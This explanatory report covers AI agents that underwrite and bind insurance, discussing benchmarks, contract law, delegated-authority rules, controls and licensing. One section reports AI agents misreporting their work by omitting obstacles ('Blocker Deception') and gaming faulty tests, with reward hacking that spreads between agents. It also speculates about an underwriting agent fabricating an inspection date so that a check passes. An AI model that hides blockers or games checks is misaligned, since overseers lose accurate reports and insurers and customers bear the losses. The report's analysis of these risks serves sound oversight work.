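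Models score lower on the new version because the test changed, not because they became worse at underwriting. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, it now tests "auditable insurance underwriting decisions using incomplete, distributed evidence". That is closer to what an unattended agent would face. But the benchmark is proprietary, so it's hard for an outsider to tell whether a typical failure is a bad decision or a good decision with poor documentation. Snorkel also has a commercial reason to publish tests that models fail.

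General ability doesn't seem to predict underwriting results well. Nemotron ranks third in underwriting but last of 14 models on Snorkel's broader index of digital work.

A Chinese benchmark from the Central University of Finance and Economics tests models on 14,430 insurance questions. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) lists decision reasoning, actuarial work and writing compliant text among the models' main weaknesses. Models built for insurance suited the field better than general ones. Those results are a year old, and answering a question is easier to score than handling an application from start to finish.

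### Agreeing with an expert and making money

All these tests compare an AI system's answer with one that somebody has already accepted as correct. They don't measure whether premiums would cover claims, which is what an insurer needs. The invented businesses will never file claims, and even an expert's answer can lead an insurer to accept a risk that loses money. Roy and Singh acknowledge that they didn't measure loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums), and they treat their results as an upper limit on what the system would achieve at a working insurer.

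Even with real claims, it would take a long time to find out how well an AI agent underwrites. Suppose each building with the bakery's recalled panel has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fire each year, and an agent wrongly insures 50 of them. The chance that none of them has a serious fire in the first year is about 60%, so the agent would probably appear to have made no mistakes.

Tests on a fixed set of files also don't show how applicants and brokers would respond to the agent. In a real market, they may learn which wording gets an application accepted and use it. Many could then exploit the same flaw before anyone at the insurer noticed. Neither of the two underwriting studies tested for unfair discrimination, which an agent could commit while agreeing with the experts on most files.

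Results for one model may not hold for the next. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about a year old, and both developers have released stronger models since. Newer models usually do better on the same files, but on Snorkel's archived leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.3%, slightly below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The same model can also get very different scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.7% in the paper by Dsouza and colleagues and 56.3% on the leaderboard. An insurer that changes its model, or the software around it, should therefore run its tests again.

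### Unreported obstacles and cheating that spreads

A November 2026 finding about general-purpose AI agents also matters for unattended underwriting, although it doesn't come from tests of insurance work. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI said that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

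If the bakery's inspection report had failed to open, the agent might have carried on without saying so and produced a recommendation that looked just as complete as one based on the report. The insurer would then not have known to ask for another copy. An insurer shouldn't rely on the agent's summary to reveal such a failure. The insurer's software can check the log and refuse to bind if a required document never opened.

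Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

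In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A reviewer may therefore catch bad work and still leave it where other agents can copy it.

Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

The insurance equivalent might be an eligibility check that requires the date of the last electrical inspection. An agent that can't find the date could make up a plausible one, and the check would pass. If other agents use that file as a guide, they might learn to do the same. This is speculative, because Vaid tested only programming and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

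Starting a new agent for each application may be a simple way for an insurer to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The insurer could also keep rejected files out of the shared record, although Vaid leaves to future research whether removing rejected work stops cheating from spreading.

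## Whether a policy made without a person binds the insurer

An insurer whose AI agent accepts a bad risk might argue that it never agreed to the policy because nobody at the company knew about it. In the United States that argument would probably fail, because contract law stopped requiring a human decision on each sale some time ago. It is harder to say when an insurer can escape a policy that its software bound by mistake.

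### Offer, acceptance and intention

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side and an intention to be legally bound. In insurance, either side can make the offer. A customer who applies for cover is often making an offer, which the insurer accepts by binding the cover. On a website that shows a final price and a "buy" button, the insurer may be making the offer and the customer accepting it.

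Courts mostly judge whether a party intended to make a contract by what its words and conduct would reasonably convey to the other party. A manager who signs a contract without reading it has therefore still made one. By the same test, an insurer can be found to have intended a policy that its computer issued, even though nobody at the insurer had heard of the customer. This had been in doubt because lawyers used to describe a contract as a meeting of minds.

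English courts had applied this thinking to machines well before AI agents existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment on automated cryptocurrency trades, recounts two of their decisions. In 1971 Lord Denning considered a machine that issues a ticket when a customer pays. He reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying.

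In the second case, decided in 2007, insurance brokers typed customers' details into software made by Software Solutions Partners. The software calculated quotes from criteria set by each insurer, determined whether the risk was acceptable and generated the policy once the customer agreed, without referring anything to the insurer. The High Court held that insurers who used the software had undertaken to be bound by the policies it generated, even while they were unaware of them.

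That settles the matter fairly well for straight-through processing. The insurer formed a general intention when it set the criteria and let brokers use the system.

### What the statutes say about electronic agents

American legislators put the same idea into statutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model state law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Massachusetts's version, in the General Court's *Section 14*, says the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers a program that deals with a human customer.

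Section 14 is based on the idea that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. UETA's drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but in 1999 they foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for itself. They expected courts to take such abilities into account when interpreting the definition of an electronic agent.

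The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate commerce, so it also applies in New York. Congress stated in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* (2004) that it specifically intended the Act to cover insurance. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The U.S. Code defines an electronic agent as an automated means that acts, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual at the time". The definition doesn't require the program to be predictable, so it covers an AI agent that binds policies.

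Because of the word "solely", the Act removes only one objection to the contract. A party can still raise others, such as fraud or mistake. The Act also doesn't cover notices that cancel health or life insurance, so an insurer may have to send a paper letter to end a life policy that its software created.

E-SIGN doesn't specify when a program's action is attributable to someone. The United Nations' trade law commission provides a rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one directly addresses systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case.

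Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome doesn't by itself change that. To identify the user, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An insurer that rents its AI agent from a software company would be the user by all or nearly all of these measures.

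Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission was weighing several options for AI-driven contracts, including the UN model law and voluntary contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted such terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

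### State Farm's computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held an insurer to what its computer had done. A Kansas driver had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969 by not paying the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, then went to see Dame and told him about the accident.

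Dame collected the letter from the post office at about 1 p.m. and sent the cheque on to the regional office in Missouri. He didn't mention the accident or when he had received the payment. On Monday he told the local claims adjuster, who phoned the claims superintendent. The superintendent then warned the division that processed policies that Bockhorst's coverage was in question.

Meanwhile that division had entered the cheque into its computer. With no information about the accident, the computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, 44 minutes before the crash. State Farm mailed the notice on October 10. It didn't tell Bockhorst that he wasn't covered until November 18, and it later refunded his money.

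State Farm argued that it hadn't knowingly given up its right to refuse him, because the reinstatement came from the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer", in the court's paraphrase. Judge Murrah rejected this, writing that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". He reasoned that the processing division might have learned of the accident too late to take the payment out of the computer, but other employees knew all about it before the notice went out, and a company can't separate one department's knowledge from another's. State Farm also conceded that if Dame had reported the accident, nobody would have put the payment into the computer.

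The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests. The court held that State Farm had waived its right to refuse coverage. Waiver requires knowledge of the relevant facts, which State Farm's staff had. Bockhorst had also been completely open, and the court distinguished his case from earlier ones in which customers had hidden a loss. An insurer whose employees didn't know the relevant facts could argue that the decision doesn't apply to it.

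Judge Murrah also reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers and operators tell it to do. That was true of a machine that processed cheques in 1969, but it doesn't describe an AI agent well when the agent reads a nine-page inspection report and draws its own conclusion.

### Software as an agent, and what the customer may believe

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties. Software can't agree to anything, owe a duty or pay damages, so an "electronic agent" is not an agent in the sense that a human insurance agent is. E-SIGN's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities, and a program is none of these. UNCITRAL's guide calls automated systems tools with no will or legal personality of their own, and the Model Law avoids the word "decision" for what they produce.

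This makes the insurer's position worse. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the insurer can say that somebody else made the promise, but it can't say that when it used a tool.

Air Canada tried a version of this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket date. The chatbot linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

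Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

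The claim in Moffatt was for negligent misrepresentation, so the case is not a ruling that a chatbot can make a contract. This affects how much a customer could recover if an insurer's AI agent tells them that a policy covers theft from a car when the policy excludes it. Under Moffatt's reasoning, damages would put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. The damages could be as much as the insurance claim if the customer would have bought a policy elsewhere that covered the theft, but might be only the premium if no insurer would have covered it.

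When a human agent makes a promise without permission, courts often protect the customer through apparent authority. The insurer has to honour the promise if its own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe the agent had permission. For example, an insurer that gives someone an office, a company email address and application forms can't rely on a secret instruction not to insure restaurants.

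The doctrine concerns someone who acts for another, so strictly it doesn't fit software, but its test still works well. A customer who chats on the insurer's own website, pays through its checkout and receives a policy number has good reason to think that the insurer has agreed, and all of those signs come from the insurer. A prominent notice that an underwriter must approve any cover above $1 million would make it unreasonable to rely on the chat for more. A customer who tried to trick the AI agent with hidden instructions couldn't reasonably rely on the chat either.

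Apparent authority is harder to apply to AI agents in one respect. A human agent can't create it merely by claiming to have it, because the customer's belief in that authority must come from something the insurer did. An AI agent on the insurer's website might write, "I'm allowed to waive the electrical rule for you." After Moffatt, it seems better to treat this as the insurer's statement than as the agent's own claim, because the insurer chose to publish whatever the software wrote and the customer has no other company source to check it against.

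### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine v B2C2 deals with mistakes in contracts made between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and failed to update one of its programs, which could then no longer fetch outside prices. The exchange was left with fewer orders. Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers as people who might be unable to repay their loans and began buying ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.

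B2C2, a trading firm, offered the best price available. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange had too few orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so the judges considered what the people who wrote or ran them knew, from the time of programming until the trade. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. The trial judge had found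 that he mainly wanted to protect his firm against unexpected events.

The majority also thought that the buyers had made the wrong kind of mistake. The buyers had assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract, since both programs had run exactly as written.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's email to Quoine on the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and using them shouldn't commit people to results that everyone can see are errors.

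Mance's test seems better for AI agents because the majority's test depends on a programmer who chose the output in advance. The engineers who trained a language model knew nothing about the businesses it would insure, such as a bakery. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for this problem. When an AI system with no fixed output makes the contract and no person is involved at the time, it is unclear whose state of mind a court should examine.

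### The objection from unpredictability

Some lawyers would go further and ask whether there is a contract at all. In *Agentic commerce*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin asks whether attributing intention to a user stretches the idea too far when the user's AI system sets terms by its own "judgement". The firm quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a promise. An insurer that tells an AI agent to accept sensible small businesses has arguably not agreed to anything in particular, unlike one that tells a rating engine to accept brick houses.

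The counterargument is that the insurer chose to deploy the agent, gave it a tool that binds coverage and kept the premiums. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. A human underwriter told to use good judgement may also accept an application that no manager would have predicted, and the policy still binds the insurer.

The reply is much stronger when the question is whether a contract exists. The customer sees a price, a payment form and a policy number, but can't see how precise the instructions behind them were. If vague instructions could undo a policy, insurers would gain from writing them badly. The objection is more useful when a court has to decide what the insurer knew or whether it made a mistake, because those rules depend on somebody's state of mind.

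### The bakery's claim

The bakery's policy almost certainly binds the insurer. UETA covers dealings between a person and an insurer's electronic agent, and the $800,000 of cover was within the agent's $1 million limit. The rule against recalled electrical panels was in the underwriting guidelines, which the owner never saw, and wasn't an exclusion in the policy. Unless the insurer can undo the contract, it owes the $300,000, less any deductible.

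Since the owner answered truthfully, the insurer's best hope is the law of mistake. UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine, but ordinary contract law governs the machine's own errors. In most of the US, a party can undo a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract, made the deal materially worse for that party and wasn't a risk it had taken on. The party must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

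The panel might well count as a basic assumption, but the rest is difficult for the insurer. The owner supplied an accurate report and never saw the agent's note that an electrician had replaced the panel. The insurer also had page six, which mentioned a plan to replace the panel in May. The court in Bockhorst's case said that someone with information that would lead a prudent person to ask a question is treated as knowing the answer, if the answer was easy to get. People held the information in that case, and only software had read it here, but a court should probably treat the two alike. Otherwise an insurer could improve its legal position by making sure that no employee opened a file.

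It would matter if the mistake had been obvious to the owner. If the consent screen had said "Panel replaced: May" and the owner had noticed the error but clicked anyway, the insurer could argue that the owner knew of the error, and perhaps also that the owner had confirmed a false statement. If the premium had come out as $4.20 instead of $4,200, no bakery owner could think the insurer meant to charge that for a year's cover, and courts have long refused to let buyers snap up such offers.

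The rule in Quoine would treat the two errors differently. A wrong price is a mistake about a term of the contract. The state of the panel is a fact outside the contract's terms, and the Singapore judges followed English cases in which a party mistaken about such a fact remained bound even though the other side had noticed the mistake.

UNCITRAL's Model Law has an optional article for these situations. The customer can't rely on an automated action if the insurer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the insurer didn't expect it. The bakery's insurer might not meet the first condition. In the experiment by Richardson and colleagues, even the best system sometimes made a decision when a key fact was missing. An insurer that has seen results like these could hardly argue that a misread report was unexpected, although a $4.20 premium from a fixed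 rating engine would be.

When the insurer discovers its error also matters. Mance was willing to reverse the cryptocurrency trades partly because B2C2 could return the bitcoin without harm to itself or anyone else. If the bakery's insurer had discovered its error in the second week, it could have given notice of cancellation, and the owner could have replaced the panel or found another insurer. After the fire the owner can do neither, so undoing the policy would leave the bakery worse off than if the insurer had refused coverage in July.

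## How insurers limit who may bind, and how the limits apply to software

The bakery's insurer probably can't get out of the policy after the fire, so its best chance was to stop its AI agent from binding the policy in July. Insurers have long had the same problem with people, so they put each person's authority in writing, in a letter to an employee or a contract with an outside firm. Some of the terms are limits that software can apply at least as well as a person, but others depend on having a person to hold responsible.

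### The contract with a managing general agent

The main American text is the NAIC's *Managing General Agents Act* (Model 225, 2002). Most states have adopted a version of it or a similar rule, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What insurance pros should know about MGA regulation* (2020).

Under the Act, an MGA needs a written contract with an insurer before it can place business with that insurer. The contract must include underwriting guidelines that state the most premium the MGA may write in a year, the basis of its rates, the types of risk, the maximum limits of liability, the exclusions, the territory, the cancellation rules and the longest policy period. The MGA must send accounts at least monthly and keep records that the insurer and the regulator can inspect. The MGA can't transfer the contract or appoint another MGA under it. The insurer can end the contract for cause by written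 notice, and can suspend the MGA's underwriting authority while they dispute the cause.

These rules do not require a human to accept each policy. The Act defines underwriting as the authority to accept or reject risk for the insurer, and a "person" under the Act can be a business. The MGA itself therefore holds the authority and needs a producer's licence, and it can use software to exercise that authority unless its contract prohibits this. The insurer remains responsible because the Act treats the MGA's acts as the insurer's own.

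The Act does reserve one kind of decision for a human. Only an officer of the insurer with no ties to the MGA may bind reinsurance, which is insurance between insurers, or commit the insurer to a syndicate. The MGA may still bind some reinsurance of individual risks without that officer if the insurer has already agreed the list of reinsurers, the coverage and the amounts.

The insurer also has to review the MGA's underwriting and claims work on site at least twice a year. That made sense when underwriters worked in an office with paper files. At an MGA that binds by software, a reviewer would learn more from the software's logs than from a site visit, and six months is a long time to leave them unchecked.

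A larger weakness is that the Act covers only outside firms. The bakery's insurer ran its own AI agent, so the Act would have required no contract, guidelines or review. A supplier that ran the agent for the insurer might count as an MGA. To do so, it would have to manage part of the insurer's business, write premium worth at least 5% of the insurer's surplus (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities), and also either pay sizeable claims or negotiate reinsurance. A supplier that only accepted risks would fall outside the Act, however many it accepted.

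### The names in a Lloyd's agreement

Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks. A firm called a managing agent runs each syndicate. Syndicates often delegate binding to outside firms called coverholders, which do much the same job as MGAs. Many use a model contract such as the *Binding Authority Agreement* (2018), which the Lloyd's Market Association, the managing agents' trade body, approved for coverholders outside the United States and Canada.

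The contract has blanks for the names of the people who control the agreement overall, those who may bind insurance, those responsible for issuing documents and those who may handle claims. The coverholder has to tell the underwriters when a named person stops doing the job. This includes going on holiday, if the absence would seriously impair the work and no other named person can step in. Each policy document also carries a named person's signature, which may be electronic.

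Another clause lets the coverholder bind through "an automated electronic online system" if the underwriters agree in writing, so a human need not bind every policy. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Guidance Notes* (2013), written for an earlier edition, also let a coverholder with a call centre name the manager, who could then delegate to suitable staff with the underwriters' agreement.

Lloyd's now requires fewer names in the contract itself. Under its guidance on key staff, the contract must name only whoever is responsible for its overall operation and control, and the managing agent can keep the others on a separate list. Lloyd's *Wording expectations for contracts of delegation*, updated in September 2026, still requires a person with overall responsibility, along with limits on premium income, liability and location. A coverholder with the underwriters' written consent and a human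 in charge could therefore let software bind every policy.

| Task | NAIC model act | Lloyd's model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a policy | No named person | A named person, or an automated system agreed in writing |
| Overall control | No named person | A named person |
| Binding reinsurance for the insurer | An officer of the insurer, with a narrow exception | Not part of the standard terms |
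| Type, size, place and length of policies | Limits | Limits |
| Total premium | A limit | A limit, with a warning as the total approaches it |
| Checking the work | A visit at least twice a year | Monthly or quarterly reports and a right to audit |

The clause on automated systems doesn't distinguish between a rating engine and an AI agent that interprets inspection reports. An underwriter who agreed to a web form in 2018 probably didn't mean to agree to such an agent, so a coverholder that replaces the form with an agent should ask again. The coverholder also can't delegate its binding authority to another firm, which matters if it rents the agent. The 2013 notes made an exception for outside sellers who used a system that the coverholder owned and controlled. If a software supplier controls how the agent decides, the underwriters could argue that the coverholder has delegated its authority.

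Audits also depend on people. In its guidance, the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) tells auditors to draw on file reviews, interviews and observation, to identify the individuals with specific responsibilities, and to assess whether staff know the controls. Interviews can establish whether staff understand their AI agent, but they are unlikely to reveal why it agreed to insure a particular bakery.

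Lloyd's has stricter rules for firms that sell simple insurance through a fully automatic platform, often alongside another business. As Lloyd's explains in *Digital Platform Providers*, such a firm can bind policies without becoming an approved coverholder, but it has no discretion over risks, rates or terms, which the managing agent, or a coverholder with its agreement, sets in advance. The managing agent must be able to stop sales, and it or its coverholder must have access to the sales data at least daily. The contract must also specify who turns the system off if the agreement ends. Buddy's fixed engine could probably meet these conditions, but an AI agent that decides whether a building is safe enough to insure could not.

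### Ki, an algorithm that follows a human lead

Algorithms have been accepting risks at Lloyd's for several years. Syndicates there often share a large risk. A lead underwriter negotiates the price and terms with the broker, and other syndicates follow by taking a share, called a line. In April 2020 Lloyd's approved in principle a syndicate, Ki, that would use an algorithm and only follow (Lloyd's, 2020). Ki bound its first risk later that year, with a line generated by its algorithm (Insurance Journal, 2020).

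The algorithm first assesses the quality of the risk, then sets the size of the line in light of Ki's whole portfolio. Ki says this fully automates the decision, but it also promises brokers a line on every risk in an eligible class if a "nominated syndicate", one that Ki recognises as a leader in that class, is already taking part (Ki, 2024). For those risks, the algorithm sets how much to accept, but people have largely settled whether to accept anything, because they chose the classes and leaders beforehand and the lead underwriter agreed the terms. People were even more involved at the start, since Ki planned to take only risks shown to underwriters at Brit, the insurer that set it up.

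Ki therefore shows that an established market will let a machine commit money. It is weaker support for letting an AI agent judge a file alone, because the bakery had no lead underwriter. A lead's mistake can also spread to every syndicate that follows the lead.

Ki says the algorithm "gets smarter with every quote". If so, somebody has to decide when it has changed enough to need fresh approval. Lloyd's *Delegated Underwriting Guidance* covers this under the name "Digital Follow". It advises managing agents to define the rules and limits, put someone in charge of model updates, track versions, and record inputs and decisions. They should also be able to refer unusual cases to a person, override the system and pause it. Managing agents stay responsible for the results "regardless of the level of automation applied".

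The same list would work well for AI agents, but Lloyd's presents it as a framework for judgement, not as new requirements. Work on AI in particular is at an early stage. The Lloyd's Market Association's *AI Adoption Toolkit* (2026) offers managing agents principles and templates. The association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026) received 39 responses, representing over 60% of the market's capacity. Of the respondents, 62% required human review of AI outputs and 36% hadn't fully defined who was accountable for AI systems. Underwriters mostly used AI to extract data and review documents, so few firms have probably had to write an authority for an AI agent yet.

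### Rates and wording that the agent can't invent

In the United States, many policies are also subject to a limit that the insurer can't waive. For most home, car and small-business insurance, states require insurers to file their rates and policy forms with the regulator, charge premiums calculated from the filed rates, and use the filed wording. Some states have to approve a filing before the insurer uses it, while others let the insurer use the rates and forms as soon as it files them, or file them shortly after it starts using them. States usually give more freedom to large commercial buyers and to the surplus lines market, where insurers without an ordinary state licence cover unusual risks.

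If the bakery's agent had detected that the old electrical panel was still there, it might have offered cover for an extra $300 or written an exclusion for fires that start in the panel. Either could be sensible, but the insurer couldn't lawfully offer it without having filed the surcharge or the exclusion. The agent would have to choose from the filed options, refuse the application or refer it to an underwriter.

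Software can enforce much of this. If the agent cannot enter a price, every premium has to come from the rating engine. Insurers can also restrict the policy system to assembling documents from filed forms. But if the agent misclassifies the bakery as a shop that sells bread baked elsewhere, the engine will return the filed rate for that kind of shop.

Many filings for business insurance also allow some discretion, such as a discount within a set range for good management or upkeep. The insurer has to decide whether the AI agent may use that discretion. If the agent gives bigger discounts to owners who argue well, two similar bakeries will pay different prices, and a regulator may consider that unfair discrimination.

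### How speed multiplies mistakes

Monthly reports and twice-yearly visits may be adequate when people bind a few policies a day. A simple formula shows what happens at higher volumes:

Wrongly bound policies = policies per day × share bound in error × days until detection

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume that 2% of policies are errors and that nobody notices any of them until the stated day.

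| Policies per day | Detection after 5 days | After 30 days | After 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 7,280 |

An insurer that sells 2,000 policies a day around the clock would have to notice the problem within 36 minutes to have only one wrong policy. If it still took five days to notice, it would have to reduce the error share to 0.01%. Roy and Singh's agent, even with its critic, would have wrongly bound about 1% of cases, a hundred times that share.

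The comparison is a little unfair to software, because an insurer would need 200 people each binding 10 policies a day to match that volume, and at the same error rate they would also make 200 mistakes in five days. But their mistakes would probably vary more. An AI agent that reads "replacement scheduled" as "replaced" may do so for every building whose report uses that phrase. If it misreads flood maps, one flood could lead to claims on hundreds of wrongly bound policies. Once someone finds the pattern, though, the insurer can correct it in one place and search for the other cases, which is much easier than retraining 200 underwriters.

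### An authority letter for software

An underwriter's authority letter usually states which kinds of risk the underwriter may accept, up to what amount, and when to ask someone senior. An insurer can build similar terms into the software around an AI agent, preferably into the tool the agent uses to bind coverage.

The first step is to give the agent its own login with a list of permitted actions. The agent might be allowed to quote and bind but not to cancel a policy, backdate one or change a rate. These limits don't prevent a permitted action based on a factual error, as happened at the bakery. The insurer also has to check whether permitted actions can be combined to get around a limit. For example, an agent that can't increase the cover on an existing policy may still be able to cancel it and issue a larger one. The Lloyd's model agreement closes a similar loophole for people by barring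 the coverholder from cancelling and replacing policies without written consent once either side has given notice to end the agreement.

A cap on each risk limits the damage from one bad decision. But the bakery's $800,000 was under the agent's $1 million cap. An owner could also get around the cap by buying two policies on the same building in separate chats, unless the software compares addresses.

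A cap on total premium works badly when the price is wrong. At $4,200 a policy, a $1 million cap stops the agent after 238 policies. If a fault cuts the price to $4.20, the agent can sell about 238,000. The Lloyd's Market Association agreement limits total exposure as well as premium, and an insurer should do the same for an AI agent. The running totals also have to update with each sale. If 50 copies of the agent rely on the previous night's totals, each can sell up to the full amount left under the caps.

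Automatic stops halt binding when something looks abnormal, such as a sudden jump in sales, a very low premium or a required document that wouldn't open. They would quickly catch the $4.20 policies but not the bakery, because its size and price were ordinary, so the insurer also needs someone to reread a sample of files. If 2% of policies are wrong and an employee checks 50 at random each day, there is about a 64% chance that the day's sample includes at least one bad policy, which the employee still has to recognise. An automatic stop may also leave a customer uninsured if their old policy expires at midnight and no person can take over.

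A log doesn't prevent mistakes, and to be useful afterwards it should also record the model version and the rules in force at the time. The bakery's log would contain the note "panel replaced, May", a guess that looks like a checked fact. An examiner would discover that it was a guess only by comparing the note with page six of the inspection report.

Software's clearest advantage is in revocation, because an insurer can disable an AI agent's login in seconds. The Lloyd's model agreement, by contrast, requires notice of termination to be delivered by hand or by a service that provides proof of delivery, although the underwriters can order the coverholder to stop binding immediately once notice has been served.

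A managing agent may need to be careful about pausing a coverholder's binding system. Lloyd's *Customer Oversight referrals* tells managing agents to have a good reason for removing a coverholder's authority at short notice, partly because customers may be unable to renew. They must normally notify Lloyd's first, but in exceptional circumstances can act and notify it afterwards. Pausing the only system through which a coverholder binds could have much the same effect on customers, so a managing agent should decide in advance which faults would justify it.

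Disabling the login doesn't cancel policies the agent has already bound, so overseers ask whether its actions can be reversed as well as stopped. If the insurer leaves its checkout page running, new customers may also have a good argument that they are covered. In the hypothetical case of 2,000 policies a day, the insurer would still have to find the 200 bad ones and, where the law allows, give each customer notice of cancellation. Customers who had a loss before the cancellation took effect could still claim.

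## Whether an AI agent that sells insurance needs a licence

An insurer can authorise an AI agent to bind its policies, but American states decide, through licences, who may sell insurance to the public. Under the NAIC's *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), a licence does not give its holder authority to commit an insurer, so a human agent who binds a policy needs both a licence from the state and authority from the insurer.

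US regulations do not require a licensed human to close every insurance sale. Insurers have lawfully sold policies through their websites for years without one. An article in Carrier Management (2025) therefore overstates the rules when it argues that a human eventually has to bind the business because only a licensed professional can close a sale.

### Sell, solicit and negotiate

The model act requires a licence for three activities:

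- Selling means exchanging an insurance contract for money or its equivalent, "by any means", on behalf of an insurer.
- Soliciting means attempting to sell insurance, or asking or urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company.
- Negotiating means discussing the benefits, terms or conditions of a particular contract directly with a buyer, or advising the buyer on them. It counts only if the person doing so also sells insurance or obtains it from insurers for buyers.

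Every state requires a licence to sell insurance, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*. The requirement applies to a "person", meaning an individual or a business entity. Software is neither, so an AI agent can't hold a licence or break the law by selling without one. The question is always whether the company behind it needs a licence.

Some of those companies don't need a producer licence, because the act exempts insurers. The exemption doesn't cover their employees. An employee who sells policies to the public needs a licence, but one who only underwrites and earns no commission doesn't. The AI agent read the bakery's inspection report, discussed the policy with the owner and sold it. An underwriter who earned no commission could have done the first of these without a licence, but an employee would have needed one to do the rest.

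### What a licence is meant to secure

| Requirement | Likely purpose | Could software meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam on the type of insurance, a producer's duties and state law | Basic competence | Probably, but a pass would reveal less than it does about a person |
| Minimum age of 18 and no past misconduct | Maturity and honesty | There is no real equivalent |
| Continuing education | Up-to-date knowledge | Its owner can update it |
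| Probation, suspension, revocation and fines | Deterring bad sellers and removing them | An owner can remove it, but a penalty can deter only the owner |
| A licensed producer responsible for a firm's compliance | Someone who must answer for the firm | No, but that person can answer for the software |

The licensing exam is a reasonable test for people because most don't know insurance law until they study it. Language models usually have enough knowledge, but in tests by Dsouza and colleagues, the models were inconsistent from one run to the next and struggled with unusual rules. A multiple-choice exam on state law would probably detect neither problem.

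Some grounds for revoking a licence are also easier to apply to AI agents than others. "Intentionally misrepresenting" the terms of a policy is hard to apply when software gets an exclusion wrong and nobody meant it to. "Demonstrating incompetence" is easier, because a regulator can use it against a firm that let an error-prone AI agent deal with customers.

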